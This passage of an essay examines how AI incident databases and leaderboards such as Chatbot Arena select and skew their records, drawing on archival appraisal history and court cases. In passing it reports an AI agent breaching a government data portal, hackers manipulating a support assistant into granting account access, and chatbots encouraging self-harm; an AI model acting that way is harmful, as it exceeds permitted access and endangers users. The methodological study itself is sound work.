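On February 16 the government's lawyer advised Cabinet that the papers were public records. According to a chronology on the Parliament of Australia's website, Cabinet could then either deposit them in the State Archives or get the archivist's permission to destroy them. Cabinet preferred to destroy them and asked for permission. The State Archivist replied that nobody needed the papers any longer and that they "could be lawfully destroyed", as Griffith reports. Cabinet authorized the shredding in March.

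Accounts differ on who knew what. IDM's *Heiner revisited*, which is sharply critical of the government, says Cabinet failed to tell the archivist that someone wanted the papers for court. In 1994 Griffith still considered it unclear whether the archivist, the government's lawyer or Cabinet itself had known of Coyne's plans. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the shredding broke section 129 of Queensland's Criminal Code, and an Australian Senate committee re-examined that question in 2004.

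In Jenkinson's view, the decision to discard the papers belonged to the government alone, and it could properly discard them once it had no further use for them. But the government also faced a lawsuit in which the papers might have been evidence. Its judgment that it no longer needed them for administration could not be separated from its stake in them as a possible defendant.

Schellenberg's remedy does not do much better here. An independent archivist approved the destruction, apparently in good faith, but an archivist who learns only what the government passes on can assess a file's historical value without knowing that someone needs it next month. NARA's *Consolidated Reply* (2019) explains that under US regulations, an agency acts unlawfully if it destroys records subject to a litigation hold or a pending freedom of information request, even if its disposal schedule allows it. Such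 a rule would have helped in Queensland, and so would public notice, because Coyne could then have objected before the shredding.

### Whose values?

Archivists who are independent of a record's creator can still bring their own biases to selection, a problem the profession took up in the 1970s. F. Gerald Ham, the state archivist of Wisconsin, complained that his colleagues collected whatever historians were studying, so the record followed academic fashion and left out much of ordinary life. Hans Booms, who headed West Germany's Federal Archives, doubted that archivists could step outside the values of their own society. He also rejected the East German practice of deriving selection criteria from Marxist theory. He proposed judging records by what people thought important when the records were made, using a written plan that outsiders could criticize.

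This proposal has a drawback for AI because what people think is important at any moment depends heavily on press coverage, which the repositories already favor. Booms later moved away from public opinion and toward studying what offices did. His suggestion that outsiders should criticize the plan is easier to defend, because the people who write the criteria are unlikely to notice all their own assumptions.

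Modern institutions are so entangled that no single archive holds all the evidence on any large subject. To address this, Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the documentation strategy in 1986. It is a plan for recording one issue, activity or region across many institutions. The people running it define the subject, recruit advisers from among those who make, keep and use the records, find out what evidence exists, and arrange for somebody to keep it. If nobody has recorded something important, the plan can include creating a record of it. The method is admired, but it takes a lot of work and has always been hard to fund.

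Terry Cook developed macroappraisal at Canada's national archives around 1990. Archivists who use it first ask what the institution does, which of its functions affect citizens most, and where citizens and officials are likely to clash. They then work out which offices would hold the best evidence, and only after that look at the documents to check. The order matters because archivists who start with the documents tend to judge only the ones in front of them.

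### The dispute over immigration detention records

Like other federal agencies, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) needs permission from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) to destroy records. In October 2015, ICE submitted a plan for eleven kinds of records about the immigrants it detains. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *CREW v. ICE Memorandum Opinion* (2021).

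ICE had an obvious interest in what the record showed, but it first proposed keeping its files on deaths in custody permanently. NARA's appraiser thought this unnecessary because the files "do not document significant actions of federal officials", and ICE changed the retention period to 20 years. In June 2017 the appraiser recommended approving the whole plan. A four-page memo described five of the types of records later disputed in court, including the death files, as having "little or no research value". It did not assess the research value of the sexual abuse files.

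NARA published the plan in July 2017 and received about 25,000 comments, an unprecedented number. According to NARA, 23,758 of them came through an American Civil Liberties Union petition, and most signers used its template, although 1,931 wrote something of their own. Another 187 individuals and six organizations sent written comments. Some kinds of records drew only one specific comment.

NARA then had parts of the plan changed:

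| Records | Plan published in 2017 | Plan after the first comments | Court ruling, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | Destroy after 20 years | 25 years | Approval annulled |
| Death reviews by the detention office | 20 years | 20 years | Approval annulled |
| Death reviews by internal investigators | No separate category | Keep permanently | Not at issue |
| Weekly monitoring reports | 3 years | 3 years | Approval annulled |
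| Calls to the detainee hotline | 5 years | 7 years | Approval annulled |
| Solitary confinement and other segregation files | 3 years | 7 years | Approval annulled |
| Escape reports | 7 years | 7 years | Approval upheld |

In June 2019 NARA published the revised plan and its reasons, and its *Changes to Agency Records Schedule; Request for Comments* (2019) gave the public 45 days to respond. Several commenters wrote that historians and human rights researchers would need the records. NARA answered that research use would be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future". It also said that its policy put documents of high-level decisions ahead of the perspectives of everyone involved. This is close to preferring evidential over informational value, and it disadvantaged the detainees, a problem Ham and Booms would have recognized. The Archivist of the United States approved the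 plan that December.

Two historians' associations and a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, sued. In March 2021 Judge Amit Mehta annulled the approval for five kinds of records, without ruling that the records deserved to be kept. He ruled that NARA's own policy required it to consider how researchers used such records and might use them later, that commenters had raised the issue, and that NARA had replied with "a conclusion, not an explanation of its rationale".

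Mehta made an exception for the escape reports, letting the approval stand because nobody had made a specific case for their research value. A few detailed comments therefore mattered more than the size of the petition. One came from two professors at Durham University who had used detention records in their own research and attached the paper.

Mehta also cautioned that immigration officials had once discarded records from the enforcement of the Chinese Exclusion Act, partly because they wrongly believed that other files summarized or duplicated them. Historians now consider such records priceless. Mehta cited an earlier court's warning to NARA that "summaries cannot be trusted to address all important research issues".

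Three days after the ruling, a copy of NARA's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* listed the five items as inactive and cited the court order beside each. According to NARA, as of January 2025 an older ICE schedule did not permit destroying the assault and death review files either. The public process had taken more than two years from first notice to approval, and it worked only after a lawsuit. The court awarded the plaintiffs $60,779.41 in legal fees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*.

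### What carries over to a repository

The reports in an AI repository come from journalists, courts, customers, campaigners and companies rather than a single office, and many were written to persuade somebody. Jenkinson's main objection to selection, that it compromises the impartiality of the records, loses much of its force because the collection was never impartial. Moderators can't adopt his remedy of refusing to select either, because the people who submit reports would then make the selection, and some of the most active submitters would be interested parties.

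Keeping everything is more realistic than it was in 1922, because text costs almost nothing to store. Someone still has to decide which submissions count as incidents, so that readers can tell a wrongful arrest from a complaint about a slow app. But a repository could keep a copy of nearly every submission, apart from spam and material it has no right to hold, and use its inclusion test only to decide which ones to list as incidents.

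Rejecting a newspaper article does little damage because the newspaper probably still has it, but a customer's forum post may be gone by next week. If the submission is the only other copy, rejecting it and discarding the text is much closer to what Queensland did and calls for more care.

A repository also has reason to keep rejected submissions that are individually worthless. They may have no informational value about AI, but together they have evidential value about the repository, because they show what its moderators turned away. Without them, an outsider cannot measure how selection distorts the record. Schellenberg wanted a government to preserve such evidence about itself before anyone needed it.

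### Criteria written before the case

A moderator who writes a rule before knowing which company it will help cannot tailor it to that company. The AI Incident Database's inclusion test sets such rules for the most common cases, and the guide adds a list of things that presumably do not qualify, including routine downtime. Even if thousands of people report that a chatbot is unavailable, the outage is not an incident unless it has some serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. A moderator employed by the chatbot's developer could apply this rule without appearing to have invented it for that case.

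No repository can write all its criteria in advance, however. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with moderators accepting or rejecting reports under "a growing rule set". Paeth and colleagues explain that the editors developed their guidelines over years as technologies changed and new harms appeared. The database also invites people to submit doubtful cases, because these help it settle on shared criteria. This is sensible, and Schellenberg would have expected it, but it means that moderators sometimes write a rule while judging a report about a particular company's failure.

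A repository could reduce that risk by dating each new rule, naming the case that prompted it, and testing it on several older cases involving other companies before adopting it. Atherton and McGregor already do part of this. Their guide has a version number, a date and a list of changes, and they tell moderators to organize large revisions of old entries as projects with a recoverable record of changes. They also tell moderators to leave a note when they depart from a default and the departure affects an entry's date, boundaries, attributions, named victims or merged tags. They don't require a note for admission decisions, so a moderator can waive an exclusion for one company's outage without explaining why.

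Fixed criteria can also be unfair even when moderators apply them evenly. The database requires a source that supports the essential facts. A company that settles quietly with its customers leaves moderators less evidence than one whose customers go to court, so the rule favors the more secretive company. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms inside private organizations may be underrepresented. The requirement should probably stay, because dropping it would let in rumors, but outside critics of the criteria should look for effects like this.

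A strict test for incidents excludes less from the record if reports that fail it can be kept as issues. Reports that described a danger but no harmful event used to pile up in the database's review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed the issue category for them, based on experience editing more than 1,800 incident reports. A report of an unexploited vulnerability can now stay in the database as an issue, where readers can search for it. If moderators misjudge a report, keeping it as an issue does less harm than rejecting it.

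An interested moderator, though, can also use the issue category as a less noticeable alternative to rejection. The tags that name a developer belong to incident entries, so a report classed as an issue adds nothing to the company's incident total. Keeping a report as an issue may be generous, but the decision needs a recorded reason as much as an outright rejection does.

### A reason for every rejection

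Moderators can explain their decisions briefly. When the AI Incident Database introduced "issues" as a category, it published several submissions that had not qualified as incidents, each with a one-line explanation. An article about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" did not qualify because the harm had not happened yet. One about deepfakes and internet relationships did not qualify because "we lack a specific example", and neither did one about altered street signs that fool image recognition, because nobody had exploited the weakness.

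These reasons are about as short as NARA's "little or no research value", but they are better because readers can check them. A reader can open the article on deepfakes and see whether it contains a specific example. "Not notable" would be a poor explanation for rejecting the customer's post about the invented refund rule, because nobody could check it. A good explanation would be "The post does not show that the customer bought anything because of the answer". The customer would then know to send the receipt, and an auditor could see whether moderators ask for receipts only when the complaint concerns one particular developer.

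The published examples illustrated a new category, and the current guide does not require moderators to record a reason for each rejection. Its note field is part of the incident entry, which rejected submissions never get. A repository could fix this by adding one field to the submission form for the criterion the report failed and the fact that decided it.

Mehta's ruling also suggests that an agency need not explain itself at length when the lack of value is obvious and undisputed, but must answer specific objections. A repository with two editors could meet this standard by giving a one-line explanation by default and a fuller reply to anyone who brings new evidence or points to a criterion the moderator misread. A thousand identical messages from a company's fans would need only one reply.

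### Notice before disposal

NARA gives notice of schedules, which cover whole categories of records, and handles individual files under the rules in those schedules. A repository could similarly announce changes to its criteria, the closing of a category, or the deletion of a batch of stored submissions. Holding a 45-day comment period for every rejected news story would bring a small repository to a halt. But if moderators decided to stop accepting reports about chatbots' financial advice, for example, people who had lost money that way could object before the rule took effect.

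Individual notice still makes sense when a repository is about to discard what may be the only copy of a report, though an email to the submitter might be enough. The moderator should also ask whether anyone has requested the material for a lawsuit, an investigation or a news story, since that question mattered most in Queensland.

A notice reaches only the people who check where it is published. Few detainees were probably reading the Federal Register in 2017, and the comments came mostly through organizations that did read it. A repository that announces a change only on its own website will mostly hear from companies, researchers and campaigners, so it should also write to groups that represent the people its entries describe as harmed.

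### Looking for what nobody submits

These practices apply only to reports that reach the repository, and many never do. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm may not know that an algorithm was involved, and an employer whose hiring software makes mistakes has little reason to publicize them. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database may miss harms that unfold "as ordinary administration", and tell moderators, when feasible, to search local outlets and regulators' notices and to use non-English terms. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press shows how much one such search can find, but it began because he happened to notice something. A repository that depends on chance observations by its moderators will find more of what they are already curious about.

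Samuels and Cook offer a more systematic way to choose. Moderators could begin by listing settings in which AI systems make or shape decisions about people, such as hiring, welfare, policing, medicine and customer service. For each setting, they would identify who is likely to have evidence of failures. In welfare, that might be legal aid lawyers, ombudsmen and auditors. They would then compare the list with their existing entries and search for failures in the settings with the least coverage. A two-person team could cover perhaps one setting every few months. This is less ambitious than what Samuels had in mind, but better than waiting for failures to appear in the news.

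Searching is also a form of selection, and an interested moderator can misuse it. A moderator who works for one laboratory could spend a month looking for a rival's failures and admit only entries that meet every criterion for inclusion. Reviewers would find no fault with any single decision, but the record would still be lopsided. A repository can guard against this by publishing its search plan before the search begins, using the same search terms for every company in the field, and reporting the searches that found nothing.

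## Skew: how selective reporting distorts a record and how to measure it

Skew is a systematic difference between a record and what happened that favors or harms someone, and it can occur even when every entry is true. An incomplete record is not necessarily skewed. If a repository lists one in ten failures at every company, readers can still compare the companies. Random errors favor different companies at different times, so they mostly cancel out as entries accumulate. Skew persists, and collecting more entries in the same way makes the wrong impression look better supported.

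### The filters between an event and an entry

An event has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, whose co-authors include McGregor. The customer with the invented refund rule could drop out at any of them:

1. **Detection:** someone can notice the harm. A customer who never tries to return the goods won't find out that the policy is false.
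2. **Attribution:** someone recognizes it as an AI failure. The customer may think a human wrote the answer.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and it survives. The customer may close the chat window without saving the transcript.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it. The customer may accept a voucher and keep quiet.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report. The customer may post it on a forum that no contributor reads.
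6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition. Moderators may reject the post because it proves no loss.

Moderators control the scope filter and part of the capture filter, but most of the loss happens earlier, and it is uneven. Mengesha and colleagues consider an event very likely to get through the filters if an American chatbot says something shocking, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement. Their example of an event unlikely to get through is a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system.

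The biases at each filter multiply. Suppose an incident at one company has a 70 percent chance of passing each of six filters, and an incident at another has a 77 percent chance. The gap at each filter looks small, but about 12 percent of the first company's incidents reach the database, compared with 21 percent of the second's.

### Two developers with 200 incidents each

Moderators can produce a skewed record from a perfectly balanced set of submissions. In this example, two developers cause the same number of incidents, and the public detects and reports them at the same rates:

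| Stage | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 200 | 200 |
| Incidents that someone detects (half) | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents that someone reports (40 percent of those) | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents that moderators admit (80 percent for A, 40 percent for B) | 32 | 16 |

Developer A now looks twice as bad as Developer B because the moderators admitted a larger share of the reports about A. If they had admitted 60 percent of the reports about each developer, the record would contain 24 incidents for each, and the comparison would be fair even though the record would still lack 352 of the 400 incidents, as it does now.

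Chance probably doesn't explain a gap this large. If every report had the same 60 percent chance of admission, the two totals would typically differ by four or five, and a difference of 16 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. With a tenth as many reports, a two-to-one ratio would prove very little.

Readers of the finished record see only the 32 and 16 admitted reports. They would see the same numbers if the moderators were even-handed and Developer B had caused half as many incidents. To tell the difference, they would need the 32 rejected submissions, 24 of which concern Developer B. Even then, unequal admission rates would not prove favoritism, because the reports about Developer B might have been of lower quality.

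Even a record without skew wouldn't show whose systems are safer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often the systems cause harm per use. They illustrate this with conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The researchers estimated from company figures and surveys that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of such conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60 percent to a third. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the researchers'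 model gives only a 59 percent probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling.

### Skewing a record from outside

Contributors can skew a record by choosing what reaches the moderators, without altering the record itself. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard now called Arena.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million head-to-head votes, or "battles", from Chatbot Arena. The data covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to look for models that companies were testing privately. They found 27 from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the leaderboard for models that read images. A company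 could look at the private scores, release the variant that did best, and leave the others off the public leaderboard.

Reporting only the best variant's score can raise a company's result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score rests on a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. Suppose a company tests ten identical variants whose scores follow a bell curve. Each variant has a 93.3 percent chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The chance that all ten stay below that level is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half, so the best of the ten has about an even chance of exceeding it. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score.

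| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Each of the ten scores is measured honestly, and its error is random. Choosing the highest skews the comparison because the highest score tends to be a lucky one, while a rival that submits only one model is as likely to be unlucky as lucky.

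Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, so the best of ten copies would score around 16 points above the copies' average, and the best of 27 around 21 points above.

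Their paper also gives larger numbers, which are less convincing. In one passage, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, while in another, testing 20 raised it by about 50. These can't both be right, since more tests should raise the best score more. LMArena, the operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. By LMArena's own analysis, a company gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

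LMArena also dismisses the test with identical copies because the two margins of error overlap. They do overlap, but this is a weak defense, since the company could still have published the luckier score of two equally good copies.

Variants usually differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. In the researchers' second test, two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if every company gets the same help, so much of the dispute is about who knew private testing was available. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested more of them in 2025 than OpenAI had. Willison (2024) quoted the rule on anonymous testing in April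 2024, but the quoted passage doesn't mention testing many variants and publishing one. LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly in future. A small laboratory could easily have read the policy without realizing that it allowed this.

The critics are interested parties too. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

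Their other findings concern the operator's own choices. The operator had quietly stopped showing visitors 205 of the leaderboard's 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it quietly dropped, 64 percent were open-weight or open-source. Google's and OpenAI's models had together received almost 40 percent of all battle data, compared with about 30 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. The uneven split matters because companies can train on what visitors type.

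Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to please voters.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model was in private testing before its release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and has logged changes to its method since July 2025. The April 30, 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already had these rules.

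New votes dilute the luck in a selected score. If a variant won its place with 3,000 votes and receives 3,000 more after release, about half of the lucky excess remains. The excess disappears only if the operator drops the earlier votes, which the policy does not require. Arena has also not adopted two of the critics' main recommendations, to publish the score of every private variant and to limit how many variants a company may test.

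Without that information, outsiders cannot work out how much to subtract. The table above assumes independent attempts, but variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that 27 related variants had the same effect as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive. Most leads on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, were too small to need this calculation, since 391 of 394 claims that a model beat the one just below it lacked statistical support even assuming no private testing.

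A leaderboard inflates its top score even when every company submits only one model, because the leader is probably both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks, ranked the 173 models again on each set, and checked how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the 79.2 percent scored by the two tied leaders. The top score on the test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. An operator can publish this correction without knowing anything about private testing.

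### Votes, campaigns and company disclosures

Voters can also skew a leaderboard. A visitor who recognizes a model's style can vote for it every time, and an organized group can do so in large numbers. Researchers have studied this on Chatbot Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites one such study, a 2025 paper on vote rigging by Min and colleagues. Hiding the models' names until after the vote helps only if voters cannot guess them.

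Votes can be biased even when nobody coordinates them. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes from a new format that interrupts an ordinary chat with a battle between two models. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had been answering them earlier. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. It can do this because it knows which answer was on the left and which company's model had answered earlier. Incident repositories rarely have such data about their contributors.

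Campaigners can also skew a repository with true reports. Suppose a group that opposes Developer A searches hard and reports 90 of Developer A's 100 detected incidents, while the public still reports 40 of Developer B's. If moderators admit 60 percent of each, the record will show 54 incidents against 24. Every entry is accurate, every decision is fair, and the campaign has made the record more complete, but it has also made a comparison of the two developers less fair.

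A small campaign could skew the record. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had received 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors by spring 2026, an average of 40 each, and 934 from anonymous ones. A repository shouldn't reject true reports because a campaign sent them, but it can record how each one arrived. It could then publish each company's total with and without reports from the most active contributors, so readers can see how much the total depends on them.

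Company disclosures have the opposite problem, because each company decides what to report about itself. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. A rival that published none would look better in a simple count, whether it had fewer failures, looked for them less or disclosed fewer of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs failures of AI agents, warns that vendors with mature disclosure programs become more visible in its data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that the numbers OpenAI and Anthropic publish depend on how much each invests in detection.

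The company also influences when others find out about an incident. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Someone counting June's breaches in August would have missed this one, even if the moderators were fair.

Legal duties to disclose still leave large gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with what the companies involved told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires them to describe risks that matter to investors. For half of 1,901 incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The next filings covered the type of risk behind 67 percent of system failures, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to public information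 or democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

Companies can sometimes legally omit a serious harm to the public from these filings, because it may make little difference to investors. A repository that relied on such filings would contain reports of car crashes and security holes, but very few of harms that nobody can sue over. Companies' internal records might fill the gap, but outsiders cannot analyze them, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

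### Blind double coding

In blind double coding, two people judge the same submissions without seeing each other's decisions. Reviewers should also hide the company's name where they can, although product details often reveal it.

The share of matching decisions overstates agreement, because two people who decided at random would match fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two moderators each admit 60 of 100 submissions and agree on 80. By chance they would both admit 36 percent and both reject 16 percent, so they would agree on 52 percent. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58 here. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that works for more than two people.

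*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two measures of agreement, alpha and kappa, to check its classification of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two researchers independently labeled 150 of the incidents. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag a case for a plausible worst outcome. By Krippendorff's convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. The paper therefore treats its findings about causes as provisional.

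These were trained colleagues with a shared codebook, so a repository's moderators probably would not do much better. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation in how people classified incidents in the AI Incident Database. They attribute the remaining variation partly to differences in cultural and personal experience.

Overall kappa does not reveal skew. Suppose the moderators in the example disagree about ten submissions on each of two companies. If one moderator works for the first company, rejects all ten disputed submissions about it and admits all ten about its rival, kappa is 0.58, the same as if the disagreements were random. To detect the skew, reviewers have to count the disagreements by company. This count also fails if both moderators favor the same company, because they will make the same wrong decisions.

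Language models make double coding easier, but two models from one developer may share blind spots and so make the same mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues used one Claude model to classify every incident and a smaller one to reclassify a tenth of them. The models agreed well on the type of risk (kappas from 0.88 to 0.90) and less well on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). The study's comparison with a human on 100 incidents is stronger evidence, with a kappa of 0.92. In the pilot study for its tracker, MIT found that a Claude model matched or exceeded the agreement between humans on all five classifications after researchers had refined its instructions. Testing it on new incidents would show whether the improvement holds.

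The agreement statistic is also meaningful only if two people assign labels independently. A reviewer checked the Agent Incident Registry's whole catalog but could see the existing labels. According to the registry's paper, such a review can catch mistakes but does not measure agreement.

### Comparing moderators and sending test cases

A repository with several moderators can compare how they treat similar cases. Differences in overall strictness are common and fairly harmless, but a moderator whose strictness changes with the company is a warning sign. If one moderator admits 80 percent of reports about Developer A and 40 percent about Developer B, while colleagues admit 60 and 55 percent, differences in report quality cannot easily explain the first moderator's gap.

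The comparison works best if the repository assigns submissions at random, because moderators who choose their own cases may get easier ones. It also needs many cases. With 40 reports about each developer, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between one moderator's admission rates. With 200 reports about each, the gap can still be about 10 points. The AI Incident Database has one main editor, so it would need outside reviewers to make this comparison.

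Test submissions control for the difference in report quality. Reviewers can change only the company's name in a report, as in the check suggested for the OECD's models, and send each version to a different moderator. Since the reports are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the name. Researchers use matched job applications in the same way to detect hiring discrimination.

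Good moderators of an incident database look up the source, so an invented test report would need an invented news story behind it, and it might slip into the public record. The test also takes up volunteers' time. For that reason, Singh and colleagues submitted only two identical copies of their model. It is safer for testers to use old reports that the moderators have not seen, with the agreement of whoever runs the repository, and to remove them before publication. Moderators should know that such tests happen, though not when. Test cases provide no information about incidents that never reach the repository.

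### Overlap between databases

The overlap between two lists can help estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one database lists 300 events, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 200 events, or 30 percent. If events are added to each database independently, the first probably contains about 30 percent of all events, so there were about 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. Together the databases list 440 different events, which leaves about 560 that are in neither.

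AI incident databases are not independent of each other. Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both work mainly from news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor share many sources. Suppose there were 5,000 events, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and both databases used only newspapers. The estimate would be 1,000, because the method counts only events that could have entered the lists. If the most sensational stories were also more likely to enter both databases, the databases might share 120 entries instead of 60, and the estimate would fall to 500.

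Aviation records show how strong this dependence can be. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) merged 128 accident sources and found little overlap between most of them. The overlap was concentrated among worldwide compilations, and between investigation authorities and compilations that rewrite their reports. Two compilations shared 3,354 events. When one source copies another, their agreement is no evidence of how many accidents both missed.

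Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If reviewers fail to match 20 of the 60 shared events, the measured overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart when unsure, because a missed match leaves a duplicate while a false one erases an incident. That rule is sensible for building a database, but it would inflate an estimate based on overlap.

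Researchers in other fields use more than two lists and model the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for deaths at sea. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses synthetic data and sets out six conditions for applying the method to incomplete logs of AI agents. A list from a different kind of source, such as court filings or an ombudsman's complaints, would help more than another list from newspapers.

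Reviewers can look for skew by comparing coverage for each company rather than in total. If the first database contains 40 percent of the second's events about Developer A but only 20 percent of the second's events about Developer B, it probably undercounts events about Developer B relative to Developer A. This test will miss any skew that comes from the newspapers themselves.

### What audits of AI incident databases have found

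The databases differ so much that their totals are hard to compare. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database in May 2024, and noted that the two differ slightly in scope and have different data fields. Two years later, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues kept, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

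The OECD's larger numbers come partly from duplicates. Its software groups articles within a four-day rolling window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may appear as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database had twelve matching entries, six of which described individual cases. Someone comparing only the raw counts would conclude that the OECD's monitor had much better coverage.

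These duplicates also add to the advantage of companies that settle quickly, because years of lawsuits and follow-up stories produce extra entries.

Researchers who combine the databases handle duplicates in different ways. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled all three without removing duplicates, and describes the result as a picture of responses visible in the media, not a census. Allmendinger and colleagues removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents: 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 from the OECD alone. They don't report how many incidents any two databases share, so their figures can't be used for an overlap estimate. Even with those counts, the estimate would be too low because the databases share news sources.

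Some disagreement between databases has no correct answer. Paeth and colleagues identify four kinds of ambiguity in the AI Incident Database's own entries, and each can change a company's count or how it looks:

- **Time.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped to accuse families of fraud wrongly, and nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. The choice of date can favor a company. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, databases typically dated an incident 117 days after the harm began. Using the later date for every incident made companies appear to have warned of the risk in advance in 106 more cases.
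- **Repetition.** One system can fail many people in the same way. A single entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other Tesla crashes have entries of their own.
- **Harm to society.** A recommendation algorithm may spread election falsehoods without causing an identifiable injury to anyone. The database accepts such cases, but they are hard to compare with a car crash.
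- **Missing facts.** Reporters often don't know which model was involved or how many people it harmed, and sometimes the company doesn't know either.

How a record defines "deployer" can also skew it. In April 2026 hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the system, while Allmendinger and colleagues, using the definition in the EU's AI Act, list only Meta. Either choice is unbiased if moderators apply it to every company.

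Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's articles into 14 themes and found that some receive a growing share of coverage, some receive a shrinking share, and others are covered in bursts. A decline in entries about one kind of failure may therefore mean that journalists have lost interest.

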